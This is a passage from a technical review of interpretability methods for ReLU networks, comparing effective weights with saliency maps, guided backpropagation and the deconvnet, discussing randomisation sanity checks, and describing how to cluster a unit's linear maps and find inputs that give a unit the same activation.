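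In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) found that a single rule covers both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, provided one multiplies the finished picture by the input and then removes the negative entries. Under this rule, the signal passes back through a unit if its product with the unit's activation is above a threshold. Setting the threshold to zero gives guided backpropagation. If one also adds a small positive number to every activation first, a unit no longer blocks the signal just because it is off, and the rule becomes the deconvnet's.

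### What a saliency map leaves out

Effective weights and saliency maps come from the same gradient, and for many purposes we can think of a saliency map as effective weights with some information removed. The four regions of the worked network show how much information is lost.

| Input | Effective weights | Effective bias | Saliency map | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
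| (−3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The unit has four linear maps but only two saliency maps. A small increase in x₁ raises z at one of the inputs (3, 2) and (−3, 2) and lowers it at the other, but the saliency maps at these inputs are identical. Guided backpropagation also produces two pictures, which distinguish positive from negative x₁ but don't show whether x₂ affects z.

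On real images, losing the sign is most damaging when the unit detects contrast. A unit with positive weights on the left of a patch and negative weights on the right responds to an edge that is bright on the left, and its mirror image responds to the opposite edge. Taking absolute values makes both look like the same featureless block.

The bias is also needed to check the picture against the network. Applying the effective weights to the input and adding the bias gives the unit's pre-activation, which is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 at the first input in the table. The saliency map (1, 1) gives 3 + 2 = 5 at the same input, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the network.

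Whether to target a hidden unit or a class score is more a matter of habit than of mathematics. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the gradients of class scores, but the gradient of any unit is just as easy to compute. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends gradient saliency to the activations of intermediate layers. Its method computes the signed weights, but then takes absolute values and normalises them, which removes the signs that would show which patterns raise a unit's activity and which lower it.

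Montúfar and colleagues mainly added the comparison across regions. A saliency map applies to one image. Comparing a unit's linear maps across regions requires keeping both their signs and their constants.

To explain what is new about their method, Montúfar and colleagues compare it with the deconvnet. They do not cite the saliency-map paper, although its method is closer to theirs. They describe the deconvnet as similar to their technique but give three differences. Their method assumes only that the units are piecewise linear. It looks for a unit's linear maps, whereas Zeiler and Fergus try to invert the network. It also does not need an inverse for the rectifier, which the deconvnet replaces with another rectifier. Montúfar and colleagues regard the resulting differences in implementation as minor.

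Rectifying the backward signal makes sense only if activations cannot be negative, which excludes leaky ReLU and many maxout units, while effective weights exist for all of these. Calling the three differences "minor" is accurate for the code, where one condition changes, but not for the results. If x₂ drops from 2 to 1.5 while x₁ stays at 3, z rises from 2 to 2.5 in the forward pass, as the effective weights (1, −1) predict. The guided picture (1, 0) and the deconvnet picture (0, 0) both predict no change. Montúfar and colleagues later use a unit's map to find inputs that produce a chosen activation, a calculation that a deconvnet picture would not support.

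### Why the modified pictures look so clean

Guided backpropagation discards a lot, yet its pictures look much better than raw gradients. The raw gradient of a photograph classifier tends to look like scattered noise, while the guided version shows crisp eyes, fur and whiskers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this detail comes from the input image and has little to do with the class score.

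The simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer of rectifiers, which has many filters, followed by a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. The network is untrained, and its weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Under these assumptions, guided backpropagation from any class score provably returns approximately the input image, while the saliency map and the deconvnet both return random noise.

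About half of the random filters respond positively to any one small patch of the image, and these filters point roughly in the patch's direction if we treat both as vectors. Summing many of them cancels their components perpendicular to the patch and leaves a multiple of the patch. Guided backpropagation sums only these filters, with positive coefficients, so it recovers the patch. The gradient uses the same filters, but half of its coefficients are negative, so the patch cancels too. The deconvnet has positive coefficients but also includes the filters of off units, which point away from the patch, so its sum also tends to zero.

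The number of filters this takes depends on their size. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Small filters are essential. When Nie and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with 4,096 fully connected units, guided backpropagation of a full-size photograph produced noise. Even 70,000 fully connected units, on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, did worse than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

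With max pooling, the deconvnet also starts to recover the image. An off unit outputs zero, so it can supply the maximum of its window only if every other unit there is also off. The switches therefore almost always select units that are on, and so replace the missing forward condition, as in the pooled version of the worked network. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to a random network, the deconvnet picture changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This substitute for the forward condition is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

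The theorem assumes that weights are independent random numbers, so it does not cover trained weights. For VGG-16, a trained 16-layer classifier, Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges, and that the modified methods recover the rest. They also argue that the outcome barely depends on the class, because the weights into any two units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution. This last step is weaker than the theorem, because two units can have identical histograms of weights and still connect strongly to quite different units in the layer below.

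The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they drew the pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two pictures. This distance was much larger for saliency maps than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the other two pictures hardly changed. They then kept the trained weights through the last block of convolutional layers and randomised all the later ones. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture as in the fully trained network.

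These experiments concern class scores, so they do not directly show how well the pictures separate hidden units. A unit in a low convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, and fewer layers lie between it and the pixels. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the target represents. Two units in high layers that depend on the same part of an image could easily receive similar guided pictures, and one would have to check this before interpreting either picture.

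### Tests with random weights

If a picture explains what a network has learned, it ought to change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this general test to a range of methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights in steps, starting at the output and working down, and compared the pictures after each step. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its pictures with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

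The networks were Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller ones trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. The gradient passed both tests. The output of guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports the same insensitivity for the deconvnet when the higher layers of VGG-16 are re-initialised.

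The results also bear on whether to keep the signs. Two of the methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image), still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. So the signs in these maps held most of the information about the trained network, and taking absolute values hid the effect of randomising it.

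*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a further reason to keep negative signals. Of the eight modified backward rules it tested, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, seven gave results that depended little on the parameters of later layers. Several of these rules multiply by matrices without negative entries. A long product of such matrices sends almost every starting signal in the same direction, so the choice of output class has little effect on the result at the input. Guided backpropagation loses information because of its extra rectifier instead. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value and lets positive and negative signals mix. It failed in the same way as the others when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. The plain gradient remains sensitive to the parameters of later layers.

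Two replies qualify the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tasks were too easy to be informative. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the method may highlight the digit for both a trained and a random network, and the digit is the right thing to highlight. In one of the tasks they built instead, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. So its pictures can depend on the weights, at least when the network has learned to disregard a whole object.

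Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the tests give better scores to pictures that change more, which favours noise. They proved that a common similarity measure is lowest, on average, for statistically unrelated pictures, so a method that drew random dots would score best. Gradients of rectifier networks are noisy, and this partly raises their scores. A faithful picture should also stay partly the same in these tests, because pixels that have no effect on the unchanged lower layers cannot affect the layers above.

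Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by replacing patches of the image with blurred copies, in the order given by each map, and recording how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient.

That result is compatible with everything above. Blurring a patch is a large change that probably carries the image through many linear regions, and the gradient is exact for only one of them. A method that recovers the visible structure of an object will often pick out patches whose blurring changes the output, even if it gets the weights wrong. The correctness of effective weights follows from the derivation, and neither the randomisation tests nor the blurring test bears on it.

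An effective-weight picture can be correct and still be hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, rectifies the results and adds them up. Nine units take input from each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the units that are on. In a uniform area of the image, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes. The outline of an object can therefore appear in an exact gradient even if the filter is random. A visible outline in an effective-weight picture of a convolutional unit is not by itself evidence that the unit has learned to detect it.

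### Which picture to use

Effective weights are the only one of the four methods that shows how a hidden unit weighs the pixels of a particular image. They are also the only one suitable for calculations, such as predicting the effect of a small change or comparing two regions. However, the picture they produce is often noisy.

Noise in a saliency map can accurately show how the score depends on the input. Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with random pixels. The corner had no bearing on the label and the accuracy hardly changed, yet saliency maps of the trained network were not zero there. The researchers call such maps untruthful, but a non-zero gradient in the corner means that the score still depends on those pixels after training. The map is misleading only if it is read as showing which pixels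 are relevant to the task.

Saliency maps quickly show which parts of the input a class score is sensitive to, and they work for any differentiable network, piecewise linear or not. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient methods for rapid inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents saliency maps as Simonyan and colleagues defined them, describes them as noisy, and then introduces Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map of the regions that favour a class. Grad-CAM is often the better choice when the goal is only to locate those regions.

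Guided backpropagation is also still used. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings to measure how relevant each part of the signal is to the classifier's output. The method can be a readable guide to which visible structures lie on active paths to a unit. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the results of Adebayo and colleagues as strong empirical criticism and concludes that guided pictures alone cannot support strong claims about a particular model's reasoning. Anyone who relies on a guided picture should at least redraw it for another class or unit, and for a copy of the network with random weights.

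That test is easy to pass, though. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on the maps of a new image classifier, finds little similarity after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. According to Binder and colleagues' argument, low similarity cannot establish this, because noise would score just as well.

There is now little reason to choose the deconvnet. With max pooling it does roughly what guided backpropagation does, but with more artefacts, and without pooling it does not depend on the image. Showing a unit's nine strongest responses together is still useful, though. This works equally well with effective weights, and it addresses a limitation of all four pictures, since each describes a unit's behaviour at a single input.

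## Collecting and grouping a unit's maps over a dataset

A unit's effective weights at one input describe it only within the linear region around that input. Describing the whole unit takes maps from many regions, and a trained network usually has far too many maps to look at individually, so similar ones need to be grouped. Montúfar and colleagues did this for a network trained on faces, and their procedure works for any piecewise-linear network.

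### Why one map is not enough

The worked network computes z = |x₁| − max(0, x₂ − 1). At (2, 0) its map is (1, 0), which suggests that the unit increases with x₁ and ignores x₂, but at (−3, 2) its map is (−1, −1), which suggests that the unit decreases as either input increases. Each map is exact where it applies, but anyone who saw only one would misunderstand the unit.

Szymanski and colleagues saw the same thing in their MNIST network. They drew the maps of five units in the second convolutional layer and five in the first fully connected layer, for images of a 7, a 2, a 1 and a 0. A unit's map often changed from one digit to the next, most obviously in the fully connected layer. They concluded that a unit need not detect one particular pattern, although many interpretability methods assume that it does. Since most units are off for any one image, two digits can easily reach the same upper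 unit through different lower ones. Four images and ten hand-picked units are enough to show that maps can vary a lot, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

Listing all of a unit's maps is infeasible. A third-layer unit above two layers of 1,000 rectifiers, for example, has up to 2^2000 on/off patterns below it. The practical alternative is to compute maps only at the inputs in a dataset. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some maps, but expect a large set of inputs to reveal enough of them to understand the unit better. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto and colleagues also keep only the patterns that occur in the training data.

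There can be almost as many maps as inputs. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 rectifiers on about 7,900 credit records, which produced 7,423 different activation patterns. The same architecture trained on 1,600 points in a plane produced 530 patterns, the most common of which covered 62 points. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Sattelberg and colleagues, reports that fewer than 1% of the MNIST training images share a map with another image, even in simple networks. Some of this variety is trivial. Szymanski and colleagues report that slightly perturbing an image often changes the gradient but not the classification.

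Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs that have the same pattern of active units. Each group then has a single exact affine map, so no averaging is needed. They apply this to simulated data and the Titanic passenger list. With images, most groups would contain only one image, so one has to group similar maps instead.

### The procedure

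For one hidden unit, the steps are as follows:

1. Run every input in the dataset through the network and store the unit's pre-activation.
2. Keep the inputs for which the pre-activation is positive.
3. Compute u and c at each of these inputs, with one backward pass per input.
4. Divide the maps into clusters.
5. Draw a representative map for each cluster and note how many inputs the cluster contains.
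6. Subtract the representatives from one another and draw the differences.

Montúfar and colleagues used k-means for step 4. This algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each map to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its maps, and repeats both operations until nothing changes.

Step 2 is optional, because a unit that is off still has a map, although its output is zero and the map has no effect on the layers above. One of the fully connected units that Szymanski and colleagues drew had a pre-activation of 235 for the 2 and 400 for the 0, but −215 for the 1 and −510 for the 7. Step 2 would keep only the maps for the 2 and the 0. One can cluster the other maps separately to find out what keeps the unit off.

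For all 60,000 MNIST training images, one unit's maps contain 47 million numbers, which is manageable. For 100,000 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, they contain 15 billion, or about 60 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so it is sensible to start with a random sample of the inputs.

### Raw or normalised maps

The direction of u describes how the unit weighs the pixels relative to one another, and its length describes how sensitive the unit is overall. Euclidean distance, which k-means uses, depends on both. For example, the maps (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the same pattern at different strengths, but they are 2 apart, whereas (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only about 1.41 apart. K-means with two clusters would group these three maps by putting (1, 0) and (0, 1) together.

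Dividing every map by its length fixes this, since the first two maps become identical. For maps of length 1, ranking pairs by Euclidean distance is the same as ranking them by the angle between them. Montúfar and colleagues show their maps both with and without normalisation. Normalised maps are usually better for finding patterns, but the lengths are worth keeping too, because normalisation makes a very weak map look as important as a strong one.

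Sattelberg and colleagues append the effective bias to the weights before clustering, which makes sense because they use the cluster centres to calculate outputs. For visualisation, it is safer to leave the bias out, because it can vary so widely between inputs that it could determine the clusters by itself.

An image map has one dimension per pixel, and Cheng, Na and Li (2026) warn in *REALM* that clustering by distance becomes unreliable as the number of dimensions grows. Euclidean distance also compares maps pixel by pixel, so it can treat the same stroke pattern in two slightly different positions as unrelated. Centring the images, as in MNIST, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

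Cheng and colleagues cluster on/off patterns instead of maps. They train a student network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the original network, then cluster the student's patterns and fit a new linear model to each cluster. On MNIST the clusters separate handwriting styles. One contains 1s in a formal style, another strongly slanted 1s, and a third thin upright 1s. The clusters are easy to interpret, but they describe the student, not the original network, and for images the linear models apply to learned convolutional features rather than to pixels.

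### How many clusters

K-means returns k clusters whatever the data look like, so asking for four clusters produces four pictures even if a unit's maps vary continuously or the unit has a single map plus some noise. Montúfar and colleagues used four clusters for every unit and gave no reason for that number.

Cheng and colleagues tried between 5 and 200 clusters on six datasets and found no number that suited them all. For bicycle rentals, the prediction error was lowest with 10 clusters and rose after that. For California house prices, it kept falling up to 200 clusters, although the last 50 made little difference. With more clusters, each linear model fits a smaller part of the data but has fewer examples, and a little noise is more likely to move an input to another cluster. Visualisation has no direct equivalent of prediction error, but the trade-off is the same.

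A simple safeguard is to repeat the clustering with several values of k and several sets of starting centres, and interpret only the clusters that recur across runs.

### What averaging destroys

The centre of a k-means cluster is the average of its linear maps, which may not be a map the unit ever uses. The four maps of the worked network are (1, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their average is (0, −0.5). This average gives x₁ zero weight, although changing x₁ changes z in all four regions. Its weight of −0.5 for x₂ is also wrong everywhere, since the true weight is −1 or 0. The average bias is 0.5, so the average map predicts −0.5 at (3, 2), where z is 2.

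With two clusters, k-means separates the maps with a positive weight for x₁ from those with a negative one, giving centres (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The weight of x₁ is now right, but the weight of x₂ is still an average over regions where x₂ matters and regions where it doesn't. It takes four clusters for every centre to equal a real map.

When a real unit's maps are averaged, opposite weights cancel and leave a grey area that looks just like an area the unit ignores. Averaging also removes noise, so a cluster's centre can look cleaner than any map in the cluster. Drawing the actual map closest to the centre, together with the input it came from, avoids both effects. Unlike an average, that map can be checked against a forward pass. Drawing the standard deviation of each pixel's weight within the cluster would also distinguish pixels the unit ignores from those whose weights cancel.

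The differences in step 6 are easier to read. Subtracting (−1, −1) from (1, −1) gives (2, 0), so the two maps have the same weight on x₂ and opposite weights on x₁. This reflects a real invariance, because replacing x₁ with −x₁ leaves z unchanged. However, a difference between maps does not always indicate an invariance. Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, −1) gives (0, −1), but increasing x₂ to cross from one region to the other lowers z from 3 at (3, 0) to 2 at (3, 2).

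### The Toronto Faces experiment

Montúfar and colleagues tried the procedure on the Toronto Faces Dataset, in which each face image is labelled with one of seven expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Their network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 rectifiers.

They trained it by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 discouraged large weights, and dropout switched off each unit in the first two hidden layers with a probability of one half. After every training step, they rescaled the columns of the weight matrices to unit length. The output units were sigmoids, which map a score to the range from 0 to 1. They say they used the regularisation and the sigmoid outputs to get "cleaner and sharper filters". The network misclassified 20.49% of the faces, which they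 considered reasonable for this dataset and a network without convolutions.

A first-layer unit has only one map, so for that layer they plotted the weights of 16 randomly chosen units. For each of the other two hidden layers, they took 20 random units and computed each unit's maps at all the training images that activated it. They grouped each unit's maps into four clusters with k-means and measured the largest Euclidean distance between any two of the four resulting maps. The figure shows the four units in each of these layers with the greatest such distance. They also plotted the maps of all seven output units and, for one unit in the third layer, the differences among its four maps.

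They concluded from these pictures that units in higher layers learn to be invariant to "more abstract and interesting translations", and said that the pictures make the type of invariance clear.

The pictures do support the weaker claim that some higher units in a trained network have several clearly different maps. The claim about abstraction compares layers, but the figure contains only the most variable fifth of the sampled units in each layer, so a typical third-layer unit might vary no more than a typical second-layer one. The selection also favours units with long maps, because doubling all the weights of a unit doubles the distances between its maps without changing any pattern. The unit-length constraint probably limits this effect, but the length of u also depends on which lower units are on.

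The judgement that the invariances are more abstract is based on looking at the pictures. Montúfar and colleagues do not define or measure abstraction, and the difference pictures come from a single unit. Two maps can also differ without the unit being invariant to anything that distinguishes their regions, as in the worked network. Montúfar and colleagues also constructed pairs of inputs that produce exactly the same activation. These pairs are better evidence because they test invariance directly.

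They also did not draw the same pictures for an untrained network. Even before training, a third-layer unit has more switches below it than a second-layer unit does, so its maps might vary more for that reason alone. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the variety comes from training. The training constraints also make it harder to generalise, because a network trained in the usual way might have much noisier maps.

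### Whether a few maps are enough

Sattelberg and colleagues tested clusters of maps quantitatively, by using them to classify images. They took five networks trained on MNIST and computed the linear map (weights and bias) of each of the ten output units at all 60,000 training images. They grouped each output unit's maps into k clusters. To classify a test image, they computed the output units' maps at that image, replaced each map with the nearest cluster centre, and chose the digit with the highest resulting score.

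| Network | Original accuracy | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 128 units | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Inception v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 93.8% |

A second small convolutional network gives similar results to the first. The network with one hidden layer does well even with a single cluster, which is consistent with its maps looking similar for different images. Inception's accuracy is no better than chance with one average map per digit but recovers almost completely with ten. Even with thousands of clusters, ResNet loses five percentage points of accuracy. Sattelberg and colleagues describe its maps as noisy and impossible for a person to interpret.

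They take the Inception result as a sign of redundancy and suggest that the network could be much smaller. However, the test uses the original network to compute each test image's maps, which determine the clusters that apply. The choice of clusters could therefore reveal the digit even if the centres were poor classifiers. Cheng and colleagues controlled for this problem in their own method by replacing the linear model in each cluster with the average answer for that cluster. The predictions got worse on all six datasets, so the linear models had contributed to the accuracy. The same control would show how much of Inception's 96.6% comes from the ten centres.

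The experiment uses output units, but one could apply it to a hidden unit by measuring how closely the cluster centres reproduce the unit's pre-activation. That measurement would also give a less arbitrary way to choose k than using four for every unit.

At intervals during the training of a three-layer network, Ye computed the effective weights of the whole last layer for 1,000 MNIST test images. Ye then plotted one point per image using t-SNE, which places images with similar weights near each other. By the end of training, the points had mostly grouped by digit. The 4s, 7s and 9s, which started in one cloud, had largely separated. The 1s stayed in several subclusters. Ye attributes these to different ways of writing the digit, which agrees with the handwriting styles that Cheng and colleagues found.

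Ye also plotted maps from the untrained network, a comparison missing from the faces experiment. With random weights, the 0s and 6s were already partly separate from the other digits, and the 1s already formed subclusters. Similar images tend to switch on similar sets of units, so their maps group somewhat by class even before training. Training clearly strengthened this grouping, but it is uncertain by how much, because t-SNE distorts distances and Ye reports no measurements in the original space. Each point also combines the maps of every unit in the layer, so the plots do not show whether any single unit's maps converge.

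### Grouping by the lower units involved

Several newer methods group a unit's inputs by which units in the layer below drive it. They aim to split up polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how common these units are.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) takes the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. For each image, it multiplies the activity of every lower unit by the gradient of the upper unit's activity with respect to that lower unit's activity. This gives one list of contributions per image. *PURE* clusters these lists with k-means, usually with k = 2, then treats each cluster as a "virtual" unit and assigns new images to the nearest cluster centre.

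*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) uses nearly the same quantity for language models. A neuron embedding is the list of activities a neuron receives, each multiplied by the neuron's weight for it. The sum of this list plus the bias is the neuron's pre-activation. Both methods must multiply by the activities because a fully connected unit's weights on the layer directly below are the same for every input, so the weights alone would leave nothing to cluster.

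In the worked network, the second-layer unit has weights 1, 1 and −1, and the contributions are easy to compare with the effective weights.

| Input | Contributions of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3, 0, −1 | (1, −1) |
| (−3, 2) | 0, 3, −1 | (−1, −1) |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 0) |

Foote measures cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, and merges clusters until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart. The contributions at (3, 2) and (2, 0) are 0.05 apart, and those at (3, 2) and (−3, 2) are 0.9 apart. This gives one group of inputs driven by h₁ and another driven by h₂. Applying the same rule to the effective weights gives the same two groups.

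The two approaches can give different results in larger networks. Contributions distinguish between two lower units with identical filters, even though swapping one for the other would not change the picture in pixels. They also don't reflect what happens in the layers further down. If a lower unit responds to a dog in one image and a maze in another, its contribution looks the same in both, while the effective weights may differ completely. But contributions are much less noisy than pixel weights, and they are exact for the layer below even if the network isn't piecewise linear. In a rectifier network, one could cluster the contributions and then draw the effective weights for members of each cluster.

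With Foote's threshold, the number of clusters does not have to be fixed in advance. In GPT2-small, a language model, it split one neuron's examples into six groups. Another neuron had almost 50 times as many examples of its main behaviour as of a second one, so a reader of its top examples could easily have missed the second. To catch such cases, Foote collected up to 100 examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation instead of the 100 strongest. Across all neurons, including the neuron's weights reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. The tighter clusters are encouraging, but Foote measured each version in its own space, so these figures do not establish that the groups are more meaningful.

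Dreyer and colleagues studied ResNets trained on ImageNet and used CLIP, a separate model that converts images into vectors, to compare the image patches in each cluster. Clustering by contributions separated the patches better than clustering by the activities of the unit's whole layer, for every k from 2 to 5. The activities reflect everything in the image, including objects that are irrelevant to the unit. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units they examined looked clearly mixed, such as one that responded to both printed letters and orcas. Some units seemed to respond to three things, so two clusters were too few for them.

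Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go further and replace the unit with several real ones. They cluster normalised contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that infers the number of clusters and leaves out ambiguous examples. They then divide the unit's incoming weights among new subunits. A lower unit that matters mainly to one cluster connects only to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the other weights equally. In the worked network, this gives the subunits h₁ − ½h₃ and h₂ − ½h₃, which add up to z at every input. Unlike averaging maps, this division loses no information. On the image model DINOv2, three runs on the same data produced subunits with an average similarity of 91.66%. However, subunits of different units may duplicate each other.

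Another option is to cluster the inputs by meaning, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does with the text segments that activate neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Such groups are easy to label, but they need not match differences in what the neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues found this mismatch in a unit that seemed to respond to triangular shapes. CLIP put dogs' ears and toy windmills in separate groups, although the unit apparently responded to the same shape in both.

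## Finding inputs that the unit treats alike

To find inputs that a unit treats alike, one can search for inputs that look different but give the unit the same pre-activation. This is more direct than comparing the unit's maps, because differences between the maps do not show which inputs the unit treats alike. Such inputs are also central to the theory about depth that led to these pictures.

### Folding the input space

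Montúfar and colleagues define this sameness for any map F from inputs to outputs. F identifies two neighbourhoods S and T if F(S) = F(T), which means that both produce the same set of outputs. Their example is the absolute-value map,

g(x₁, x₂) = (|x₁|, |x₂|).

The map g sends (3, 2), (−3, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2) to the same output, (3, 2). Every other point shares its output with its mirror images in the same way, so g identifies the four quadrants of the plane with one another, like folding a sheet of paper along both axes. A later layer receives only the output of g, so any boundary it creates there appears in all four quadrants of the original plane.

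Folding one coordinate once takes two rectifiers, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With more rectifiers, a layer can fold the coordinate several times. The sum

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and reaches 1 again at x = 3. The inputs 0.4, 1.6 and 2.4 therefore all give 0.4. If the next layer folds the result again, the numbers of copies multiply.

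The lower bound of 35,000 regions for three layers of ten units, mentioned earlier, comes from this construction. With two inputs, each of the first two layers can use five rectifiers per coordinate, so each folds a grid of 25 cells into one, and together they fold 625 cells into one. The third layer can cut a single cell into 56 regions, which gives 625 × 56 = 35,000.

Folds do not have to follow the axes or preserve lengths, so the regions they map onto each other can differ in size and orientation. But this construction uses hand-chosen weights, and training may not produce anything similar.

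### Staying the same within a region and across regions

Within one linear region, the pre-activation z is u·x + c, so adding d to the input changes z by u·d. Any change at right angles to u has no effect. At (3, 2) in the worked network, u is (1, −1), and the direction (1, 1) is at right angles to it. Moving in that direction to (4, 3) gives z = 4 − 2 = 2, the same as before, and z is still 2 at (100, 99). In the opposite direction, the region ends at (2, 1), where h₃ switches off.

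An image of 28 by 28 pixels can change in 784 independent directions, and 783 of them can be chosen at right angles to u. Most changes along these 783 directions would look like noise to a person, but many combinations of them would not.

A unit can also have the same value in regions where its maps differ. In the worked network, for example, z = 2 at (3, 2), (−3, 2) and (2, 0). All the inputs with z = 2 form two bent lines. One follows the line x₁ = 2 up to (2, 1), then continues diagonally through (3, 2) and (4, 3). The other is its mirror image on the left.

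So one can go from (2, 0) to (3, 2) without changing z, even though the route crosses a boundary. No such route leads from (3, 2) to (−3, 2), because it would have to cross the line x₁ = 0, where z is never above zero. These two points have the same z because of the fold, while (2, 0) and (3, 2) have the same z because the larger x₁ offsets the larger x₂.

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, recall an old result that applies to any network with piecewise-affine activation functions. The inputs that lead to a polyhedral set of outputs (one with flat faces, such as an interval) form a union of polyhedral sets, which an algorithm can compute. For z = 2 in the worked network, the pieces are four half-lines. A large network may have a piece in every linear region, so looking for individual examples is more practical.

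### Searching for an exact value

Suppose we want an input near x at which the unit has a chosen pre-activation. Moving from x by t times u changes the pre-activation by t(u·u), so within the region the right step is

t = (target − z)/(u·u).

This is also the shortest step that works, because the pre-activation changes fastest along u. But the new input may lie in another region, so one has to check by running the network on it.

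| Start | Target | u | t | New input | z there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.5 | (1, −1) | 0.25 | (3.25, 1.75) | 2.5 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | (1, −1) | 1.5 | (4.5, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| (4.5, 0.5) | 5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (5, 0.5) | 5 |
| (2, 0) | −3 | (1, 0) | −5 | (−3, 0) | 3 |
| (−3, 0) | −3 | (−1, 0) | −6 | (3, 0) | 3 |

The first search succeeds immediately. The second leaves the region because h₃ switches off when x₂ falls below 1, after which lowering x₂ further doesn't help. Recomputing the map at the new input and taking another step fixes this.

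Repeating the step does not always help. The search in the last two rows jumps back and forth between (−3, 0) and (3, 0) forever, although other inputs, such as (0, 4), do reach the target. Shorter steps would not help, because x₂ never changes and z cannot go below zero while x₂ is 0. The search has to start somewhere else. With images, a step can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range, and clipping them changes the pre-activation again.

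### Three faces with an activation of 2.5

Montúfar and colleagues chose a random unit in the third hidden layer of their faces network and found three training faces that gave it an activation close to 2.5. From each face, they searched along the unit's linear map for a point where the activation was exactly 2.5. They displayed the three resulting images with the linear map under each. They concluded that the unit responds to a wide-open mouth and open eyes and is invariant to other features, such as the eyebrows.

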